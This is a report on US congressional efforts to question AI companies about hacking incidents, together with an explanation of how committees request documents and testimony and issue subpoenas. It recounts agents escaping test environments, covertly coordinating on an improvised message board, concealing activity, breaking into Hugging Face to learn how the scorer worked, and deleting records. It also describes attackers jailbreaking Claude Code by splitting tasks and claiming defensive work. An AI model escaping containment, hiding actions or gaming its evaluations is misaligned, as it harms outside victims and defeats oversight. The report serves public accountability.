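# Congressional requests for AI companies to testify about hacking incidents involving their models

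## The hacking incidents and how Congress is organised to look into them

Since November 2025, members of the United States Congress have asked AI companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, to explain how their models came to break into other organisations' computer systems. They have sent letters, invited the companies to private briefings and called on them to testify at public hearings. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Both, like Google and Meta, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Congress looks into AI incidents under its general power to investigate, mostly through committees, because it has no special procedure for them. It has used the same power before to investigate companies that lost their customers' data.

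Two kinds of incident prompted the requests. In the first, outsiders use a model to attack a target they chose, which raises the question of how well the company monitors its customers. In the second, a developer's own model breaks into an outside system while the developer or a contractor is testing it, although nobody meant it to access that system. This raises the question of whether the company can contain its own product, and there is no outside culprit to share the blame.

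### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations worldwide. Claude Code runs the Claude model as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line and needs little guidance between steps. According to Anthropic, the attackers split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and said that the intrusions succeeded in only a small number of cases.

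The attribution to China and the count of targets both come from Anthropic. Still, this was a familiar kind of case for Congress, in which a foreign government and human operators had abused an American product. The 2026 incidents also involved an American product, but no foreign government or human operators.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and taken credentials and some internal data. The company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack, and that the log of the system's actions contained more than 17,000 events. It said it did not know whose model powered the agents and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

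Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack during a test. Developers routinely measure how well a model can hack before they decide what safeguards it needs, and they switch off some existing safeguards to see its full ability. This is reasonable only if the test environment, the computer system in which the model works, stays isolated from other systems. In this test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof.

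OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of how the agents got out of their test environment. The environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which did have one. From 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

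METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on the scale of the episode. METR is an independent group that examines developers' models and incidents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack, and some agents tried to conceal their activity.

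These figures are fairly trustworthy but incomplete. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days reading the evidence at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also reported that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data.

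OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed instead to want to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Many had a task that could not be solved as set. Consistent with this, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag from public code, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

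What people at OpenAI knew, and when, matters more for a congressional inquiry. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had knocked out Artifactory, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

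On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alarm went off on OpenAI's own network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate about the alarm of 19 July, but the announcement omitted all the warnings from May to early July. On 28 July OpenAI added that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that it never intended to release, and that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. In September, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*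 noted, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary, so it would be unfair to read bad faith into every one of these changes. But anyone in Congress who relied on the first statement alone would have had a poor picture of the incident.

### Anthropic, Meta and the contractor they shared

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, the stored record of what a model wrote and did during a test. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. It sent notice to the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents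 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open. The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its assigned target was a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain, and over four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded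 that the target was real.

Anthropic argued in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had believed that everything around them was simulated. On 9 September, after a longer analysis, it took much of this back. It wrote that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation "despite considerable evidence to the contrary", and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned, and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Anthropic had then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

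On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. The technology news site The Information had already reported, in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed some of its internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the breach to a configuration error like the one in Anthropic's cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. This difference matters for assigning responsibility. Leaving a connection open is a mistake by whoever built the test, and a careful check beforehand would have found it. OpenAI's environment also had weaknesses, but its agents had to get past a real barrier.

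Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, a contractor that builds hacking tests for frontier developers. Irregular's test environment had the open connection in all four of Anthropic's incidents and in Meta's. OpenAI, also a customer, reported on 4 August that its models had got out of an Irregular test and exploited a real website, in a case separate from the Hugging Face incident (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular had told OpenAI about it on 29 July.

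In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally left internet access on and that its engineers had not noticed that the company name they invented matched a real domain. Models from several customers had attacked that domain. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps explain why nobody caught them by reading logs.

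Irregular's account is less convincing on the extent of the problem. It traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and said the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Yet Anthropic had written in July that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reported complaints from security experts that Irregular had left key questions unanswered, and noted that the company did not give a total number of incidents. The companies also disagree about fault. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement carried by the Shepparton News, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. An investigator would need records from both Irregular and the developers to settle the matter.

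In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave its test agents internet access to make conditions closer to those of a real attacker. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI reported that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved a model from another developer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

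The time between an incident and its disclosure varied from days to more than half a year.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | About two months after detection |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Three days after it ended; eight days for OpenAI's part |
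| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, 9 September | More than seven months |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Date unclear | OpenAI, 4 August | Six days after Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Date unclear | Mann, then Meta on 5 August | Unknown |

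The long delays in Anthropic's cases were mostly because the company did not know about the incidents. It published within a week of finding the first three. The two victims it reached had not known either, which shows how hard such incidents are for outsiders to discover. Hugging Face caught its intruder and would have announced a break-in whatever OpenAI did. In Anthropic's cases, the evidence was in the logs of the developer and its contractor, and the public learned of the incidents because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish. A legislator who wants to know whether there have been others has little choice but to ask the companies.

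### Committees, chairs and majorities

Who asks a company to testify depends on how Congress divides its work. Committees do most of the investigating in both chambers, the House of Representatives (435 voting members) and the Senate (100). Each chamber's rules assign subjects to its committees. The committee assigned a subject, called the committee of jurisdiction, considers bills on that subject and may investigate it. Most committees also have subcommittees, smaller groups of their members that cover narrower subjects and hold many of the hearings.

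The party with the most seats in a chamber normally forms its majority and takes most of the seats on nearly every committee. One of its members chairs each committee. The chair decides when the committee meets, what it discusses and whom it invites, and directs most of the staff, who do much of the reading and questioning. The senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, also has staff and can question witnesses and write to any company, but cannot schedule a hearing.

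Republicans won both chambers in the 2024 election, so they chaired the committees when the incidents of 2025 and 2026 came to light. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent a long list of questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wrote that Congress must hold oversight hearings (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not schedule a hearing themselves. They sent the questions in a member letter, which legislators sign on their own account and which a company may ignore.

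Neither chamber of Congress has a standing committee devoted solely to AI, but several committees can claim jurisdiction over an AI hacking incident through other subjects they oversee.

| What the incident touches | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Security of civilian networks and critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Business conduct and consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
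| Technical standards and the testing of AI models | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Criminal law on computer intrusion | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Foreign intelligence services | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Select Committee on Intelligence |

The House also has a Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which may investigate almost any matter, including one that belongs to another committee. The Senate's nearest equivalent is the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which is part of the homeland security committee.

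The espionage campaign fitted this scheme fairly well. The homeland security and intelligence committees routinely deal with foreign hackers attacking companies and government agencies, and the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify about the campaign. The break-ins during testing are harder to assign to a committee. An American company's software accidentally damaged another company's systems, which could be considered a question of product safety, computer crime, technical standards or network security, each handled by a different committee.

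A chair's interest can matter more than a panel's name in determining where Congress takes up an issue. The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 on attacks by AI agents, at which the Hugging Face break-in was a main subject, took place in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The subcommittee's only evident link to the subject was that its parent committee covers homeland security. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, used the hearing to ask whether developers should pay for the damage that their systems cause.

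These loose boundaries help oversight because no single chair can block an inquiry by declining to take up the subject. But several committees may ask the same company the same basic questions, with none staying on the matter long enough to work through the logs. Companies may receive a request from almost anywhere in Congress, and each time they have to work out how much authority is behind it.

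That authority also lasts only until January 2027, when the members elected on 3 November 2026 take their seats and each chamber settles its committee assignments again. If a chamber's majority changes hands, its committee chairs lose control of the calendar and staff, and their inquiries continue only if their successors want them to.

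## Letters, invitations and subpoenas: who in Congress can ask and who can compel

Only a subpoena legally obliges a company to answer Congress, so a company may turn down any other request. Some requests still carry weight because the sender could follow them with a subpoena. Committee chairs can often do this, but members of the minority cannot, however many of them sign a request.

The steps below run from weakest to strongest, though a chair may skip any of them.

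| Step | Who may take it | Does it bind? | What usually follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member letter | Any legislator, alone or with others | No | Public criticism, a second letter or an appeal to a chair |
| Request to preserve records | Any legislator, but usually a chair | Not by itself | Often nothing, until a committee asks for the records |
| Committee request for documents or a briefing | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | No | Reminders from staff, then talk of a subpoena |
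| Invitation to testify | The chair who is holding the hearing | No | Public criticism, a hearing without the witness or a subpoena |
| Transcribed interview | Committee staff, on the chair's behalf | No | A subpoena for a deposition |
| Deposition | Most House chairs, and Senate committees with special authority | Yes, if a subpoena comes with it | A threat of contempt, if there is a subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee by vote, or a chair with delegated power | Yes | Negotiation, then possibly contempt proceedings |

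### Requests that a company may decline

A letter from a member of Congress works mainly through publicity. In April 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after source code for Claude Code leaked for the second time in over a year. Gottheimer shared the letter exclusively with a news outlet. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reported that he asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and further attacks from outside. He also asked why the company had rolled back certain safety protocols. Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging a release had caused the leak, and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The statement did not address the safety protocols, and Gottheimer had no power to make the company say more.

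A larger group of signatories has the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent some information in reply to the letters that Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote on 10 August 2026. On 2 September Casar told OpenAI that its response was insufficient because it had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), but he could do no more than write again.

In a preservation request, Congress asks a company not to delete records that lawmakers may want later. The company does not hand over any documents in response, but if it later deletes relevant files, it will struggle to argue that it did so innocently. Destroying records to obstruct a committee's inquiry is a federal crime. These requests may be more useful than usual in AI incidents, because the companies' own logs are often the only evidence.

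A committee request can ask for the same things as a member letter, but it comes from a chair acting for the committee. Often the chair wants a briefing, which suits both sides. Staff can ask basic questions without an audience, while the company chooses whom to send and usually leaves no transcript. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their advanced hacking-capable models (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic described its briefing as part of an ongoing engagement. Private briefings are therefore fairly routine for these companies, and agreeing to one is weak evidence of openness about a particular incident.

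An invitation to testify asks a named person, or someone the company picks, to answer questions at a hearing. A witness who comes voluntarily may still have to take an oath, which obliges them to answer truthfully but, unlike a subpoena, doesn't require them to attend.

In a transcribed interview, a more searching voluntary step, committee staff question the witness in private and keep a word-for-word record. According to the law firm Covington & Burling's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), many witnesses who give Congress non-public testimony do so in this form. Committees scheduled such interviews for 1 and 2 December 2026 with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and the company's general counsel. One subject was how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China despite export controls.

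Legislators disagreed about the Nvidia interviews. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted a public hearing in addition to the interviews. Jim Himes, his counterpart on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chair had kept the committee out of them. The majority decides who can question a witness, even one who is willing to appear.

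### Depositions

The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, explained that in a deposition, committee staff or members question a witness under oath and a reporter transcribes the answers. The chairs of the House Intelligence Committee and every standing House committee except the Rules Committee can order a deposition after consulting the ranking member. Under the general House regulations, lawyers for the majority and minority take turns asking questions for up to an hour each. The witness can bring two lawyers, and the chair rules on objections. Several committees' rules let a witness refuse to answer a question only to preserve a legal privilege.

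A Senate committee can take depositions only if the Senate has specifically granted it that power. Otherwise, it can subpoena a witness only to a hearing with at least one senator present. The Senate homeland security committee has its own deposition rules, but Covington notes that the committee cannot start enforcement against a witness who ignores a deposition notice unless a subpoena came with the notice.

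On a technical subject, an hour of questions from a prepared lawyer is much more useful than the few minutes each member gets at a hearing. Staff could question an OpenAI engineer about each warning that preceded the Hugging Face attack and show the engineer the relevant messages. The engineer's interests might differ from the company's. Under the Senate committee's rules, the chair may find that a company's lawyer has a conflict of interest and require an employee to bring a personal lawyer.

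### How committees authorise subpoenas

Subpoena power belongs to committees and subcommittees, not to individual members. In the House, clause 2(m) of Rule XI lets a committee order witnesses to appear and companies to produce documents. By default, the committee must approve a subpoena by vote, with a majority of its members present. The clause also lets the committee delegate that decision to its chair, and most House committees have done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026).

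Paragraph 1 of Senate Rule XXVI gives Senate committees and subcommittees the same power but sets no procedure for using it, so each committee writes its own. Most require the chair to get the ranking member's agreement or win a vote. The rules for 2025 and 2026 differ considerably among the committees that could take up an AI hacking incident.

| Panel | Who can authorise a subpoena | What the ranking member can do |
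|---|---|---|
| House Homeland Security | Chair of the full committee | Receive notice; the chair consults 24 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Energy and Commerce | Chair of the full committee | Receive notice; the chair consults 72 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Chair | Receive notice; the chair consults 24 hours ahead where practicable |
| House Judiciary | Chair, or a committee or subcommittee vote | See a draft a day ahead, except in an emergency |
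| House Intelligence | Chair, or a committee vote | Give an opinion beforehand |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Chair | Nothing |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Chair | Receive 72 hours' notice, unless the chair certifies urgency |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Chair | Receive notice |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Chair with the ranking member's approval, or a committee vote | Object within 72 hours and force a vote |
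| Senate Judiciary | Chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote | Withhold agreement and force a vote |
| Senate Intelligence | The committee | Vote against it |

When a House committee's rules require the chair to consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena, the chair can still sign it over the ranking member's objections. The Oversight Committee's subpoena rule does not require consultation. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), an article by K&L Gates lawyers in National Law Review, describes a duty to consult on Oversight subpoenas too, perhaps because the committee's rules require consultation for depositions.

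The chair of the Senate homeland security committee can issue subpoenas alone, which is unusual in the Senate. Senators gave the chair that power in 2025, Bloomberg Law reported, and considered giving it to the commerce committee's chair, Ted Cruz, who wanted it. The commerce committee's rule still requires the ranking member's approval or a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the commerce committee rules that Covington described in 2025, a vote on a subpoena needed a majority of the committee present, including at least one minority member, so the minority could block the vote by staying away.

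The Congressional Research Service has testified to Congress that the recipient of a validly issued committee subpoena has a legal duty to comply unless a privilege or another legal justification applies. Only the full House can authorise enforcement of a House committee's subpoena, so a chair who issues one alone still needs a majority of the House to enforce it.

Neither chamber requires its committees to announce subpoenas, so the public may never learn of one. The Congressional Research Service says that comprehensive figures on how often committees issue subpoenas are not readily available. The House Homeland Security Committee can also forbid a recipient to disclose a subpoena if the ranking member or the committee agrees that the security of information or the progress of the investigation requires it. The published letters to AI companies are therefore an incomplete guide to what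 Congress has asked of them.

### Why chairs usually invite first

An invitation is quicker than a subpoena, particularly in the Senate, where the ranking member may have to agree to a subpoena. A company that accepts an invitation is also a more useful witness, because it may explain how its systems work and which documents are worth reading. A company under subpoena has every reason to read the wording narrowly and let its lawyers argue over each item. Threatening a subpoena is often more useful than issuing one, partly because a chair who issues a subpoena and fails to enforce it loses credibility with the next company.

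A voluntary request lets the company decide what to share. The company can answer only the easy questions, offer a policy executive when the committee needs an engineer, and take its time. A chair who already has specific evidence, such as a reference to an internal message, may do better to go straight to a subpoena.

Some witnesses are willing to cooperate but want a subpoena for legal cover, usually because a confidentiality agreement or privacy law restricts what they can disclose. Congressional staff call this a "friendly" subpoena. It lets the witness tell the other party to an agreement that disclosure was legally required. Irregular, the testing contractor, would have an obvious use for one if its contracts restrict what it can say about a customer's tests. An employee who wants to talk to Congress without appearing to have volunteered might also want one.

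A committee can subpoena witnesses who decline an invitation, as the Senate Judiciary Committee did for its hearing of 31 January 2024 on the sexual exploitation of children online. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok agreed to testify. The committee said the chief executives of X, Snap and Discord had refused during weeks of negotiation, and it subpoenaed all three in November 2023. X and Discord would not accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee turned to the US Marshals Service to deliver them in person. All five executives appeared.

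The committee's rules at the time required the chair to get either the ranking member's approval or a committee vote before issuing a subpoena, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 118th Congress* (2023). Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair, and Lindsey Graham, the ranking Republican, announced the subpoenas together. Child safety is one of the easiest subjects for the two parties in Congress to agree on. Inquiries into AI companies may not always get the same support, although the letters about the Hugging Face break-in came from both parties.

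An executive who testifies voluntarily before the House Judiciary Committee but declines to discuss an incident could, in principle, be subpoenaed the same day. The committee's chair normally has to show the ranking member a draft subpoena a day in advance, but may skip this in an emergency. The committee's rules give as an example of an emergency a voluntary witness who refuses to answer a question.

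### What the definitions mean for the requests of 2026

On 10 August, the day Casar's group wrote to the companies, Casar and 18 other House Democrats wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. They urged him to schedule open hearings immediately, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies answering questions under oath. They also wanted to hear from independent experts. The letter, published by Casar's office, covered job losses as well as the hacking incidents.

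This was a member letter requesting sworn testimony, and it was addressed to another legislator, Speaker Johnson. It placed no duty on OpenAI or Anthropic, and the members did not ask the companies for documents. The letter did not mention subpoenas, so a chair could have granted the whole request by inviting the executives and swearing them in. The Speaker has great influence over committee chairs, but the chairs call hearings, which is presumably why the members asked Johnson to work with the committees of jurisdiction.

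Delia Ramirez, the ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, co-led the letter, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). She had already signed a stronger request with the subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles. On 3 August, they announced that they had sent Sam Altman a letter, dated 31 July, asking OpenAI for a briefing "as soon as possible" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

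Ogles's signature made this a committee request, though a mild one. The letter, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), set no deadline, listed no documents and did not mention a subpoena. It also did not ask Altman to attend in person, so OpenAI could have met the request by sending its head of security. The members wanted to know how the models had overcome their controls and why OpenAI had apparently failed to detect them in real time, which a well-prepared engineer would probably have explained better than Altman.

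Ogles could not have issued a subpoena on his own, because the committee's rules delegate that power to the chair of the full committee, Andrew Garbarino, and not to subcommittee chairs. A subpoena would also have had to demand testimony or documents, since it cannot compel the informal conversation the committee had asked for.

Whether a Senate subcommittee chair can subpoena alone depends on the subcommittee. The obvious one to test is Josh Hawley's disaster-management subcommittee, which opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Its parent committee's chair can act after giving notice, and so can the chair of its sister panel, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Hawley has less freedom. Under the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025), a subpoena for a hearing goes through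 these steps:

1. Hawley notifies the ranking member, Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey.
2. If Kim approves, or does not object within two working days, Hawley can authorise the subpoena.
3. If Kim objects, Hawley needs a vote of the subcommittee.
4. Hawley then notifies the chair and ranking member of the full committee and waits two more weekdays, unless both of them waive the wait or he certifies in writing that the matter is urgent.

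So Hawley can act without Kim's consent if Kim stays silent, but he cannot override an objection alone. The full committee's leaders are notified but have no veto. Hawley would probably win a vote, since the subcommittee had four Republicans and three Democrats when The Census Project's *Revisions to Census Oversight Committees in the 119th Congress* (2025) listed its members. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported that one of the Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, sent Altman a separate letter about the OpenAI agents' wider activity, so he seems unlikely to have objected to compelling an answer.

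The subcommittee cannot, however, consider business unless at least a third of its members are present, including one from the minority. If all three Democrats opposed a subpoena, they could try to prevent the vote by staying away. This may never matter, since the subcommittee has seven members and the subject interests both parties.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A week later they had secured at least 250 of the 435 House seats, according to K&L Gates's analysis. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) gives their final Senate total as 56 of 100, including two independents who vote with them. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, when Hakeem Jeffries will almost certainly replace Johnson as Speaker. That would give the 19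 Democrats who wrote in August a more receptive Speaker to ask. Johnson does not plan to stay on as the Republican leader, according to WGCU's *Democrats usher in new era* (2026).

No chair is official yet. In the House, a party committee recommends names, the Democratic members vote on them and the full House then confirms the list, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explained. The likely names for the most relevant committees are nonetheless fairly clear:

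| Committee | Who is likely to take the chair |
|---|---|
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Robert Garcia of California |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin of Maryland |
| House Homeland Security | Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, now the ranking member |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone of New Jersey, now the ranking member |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Zoe Lofgren of California, who is seeking the post |
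| House Intelligence | Jim Himes of Connecticut, now the ranking member |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Maria Cantwell of Washington |
| Senate Judiciary | Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island |

Thompson, Pallone and Himes are the least certain names, because they are included on the assumption that ranking members will become chairs when the majority changes, as is customary. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists Thompson as its senior Democrat.

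Casar's request for OpenAI's logs would be the easiest to turn into an order, because he sits on the Oversight Committee, whose chair can issue a subpoena without consulting anyone. At least four of the others who wrote to Johnson also sit on the committee: Yassamin Ansari, Ro Khanna, Stephen Lynch and Rashida Tlaib. If they persuade Garcia, the committee could compel both the logs and the chief executives' testimony within days of organising itself. The briefing request could become an order in a similar way through the Homeland Security Committee. Ramirez wants to chair that committee's oversight subcommittee, according to Hendrix and Jackson, but under the present rules she would still need the full committee's chair to sign a subpoena.

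Hawley's inquiry is in a weaker position because he will lose the chair. Hassan could take over the inquiry and subpoena OpenAI after giving notice, using a power that Republicans gave the committee's chair in 2025. Cantwell and Whitehouse could issue subpoenas only with the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. A chair would have to adopt Gottheimer's questions to Anthropic.

Each new chair would have to send a new demand, under rules that each committee will adopt in early 2027. K&L Gates thinks the Oversight Committee is unlikely to limit its own powers, and most of the other committees seem unlikely to limit theirs. The Republican chairs keep their current powers until 3 January, but they have little time to use them, and House subpoenas normally lapse when a Congress ends.

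The main doubt is whether the new chairs will pay much attention to AI companies. Garcia and Raskin have talked mostly about corruption in the Trump administration. But Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'* quoted a forecast by the political newsletter Punchbowl News that Democrats would want to question Altman and Amodei about their products. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* also argued that if the administration resists demands for documents, investigators may instead subpoena private businesses, which take a greater risk by refusing.

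Hassan has made the most concrete plans. National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* (2026) reports that her office has advertised for investigators and a policy adviser on AI security and safety. She has said that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the hearing was prompted by a test in which government auditors got four widely used chatbots to produce plans for terrorist attacks. That test concerned how people misuse AI products, so Hassan would have to widen the hearing or hold another to find out how the developers' own models escaped their test environments.

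## What a subpoena can reach, and what a company may withhold

A chair who can sign a subpoena still has to ask for something that Congress may lawfully demand. The Constitution does not mention investigations or subpoenas. The Supreme Court has inferred the power to investigate from the power to make laws, and its limits follow from the same reasoning. A subpoena to an AI company is valid if three things are true:

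1. The inquiry has a legislative purpose, meaning that what the committee learns could help Congress to make, change or repeal a law, or to judge how an existing one is working.
2. The subject lies within the authority that the House or Senate has given the committee.
3. Each question or document is pertinent, meaning that it bears on the subject of the inquiry.

A company under subpoena may still withhold material that a constitutional right protects. It is less settled whether it may also withhold what it told its lawyers, and it may not withhold material only because it is commercially secret.

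### What counts as a legislative purpose

The modern rule comes from the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, which concerned leases of government oil land. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court considered a Senate inquiry into why the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute the people involved. The senators demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen, but a lower court blocked them because it thought they really wanted to put the attorney general on trial.

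The Supreme Court disagreed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) sets out its reasons. A legislature cannot legislate wisely about conditions it does not understand. Other people often have the information it lacks, requests often fail to produce it, and what people volunteer is not always accurate or complete. Congress therefore needs a way to make people provide it. Because Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department did its work, the Court presumed that the senators' real aim was to do so.

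Later cases confirmed how far the power extends. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court said that Congress may study existing laws, proposed laws and defects in the country's social, economic or political system. In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), it said that the power to inquire is as broad as the power to pass laws and spend money. *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) added that an inquiry needs no predictable result, because any research sometimes proves unproductive.

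An AI company would struggle to defeat a subpoena under such a loose test. Congress could pass a law on how developers isolate their test environments, how soon they must report a break-in, or who pays for the damage. A committee could plausibly say that records of a real break-in would help it write any of these laws, and it would not need to have drafted a bill first.

Because Congress may investigate only to help it legislate, it may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure. It also may not use a subpoena to enforce the law or try someone for wrongdoing, which is the work of prosecutors and courts. The Supreme Court restated both limits in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020). However, *Barenblatt* also established that judges should not examine legislators' motives when an inquiry is otherwise valid, so an inquiry can have a legislative purpose even if a senator plainly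 wants to embarrass a chief executive.

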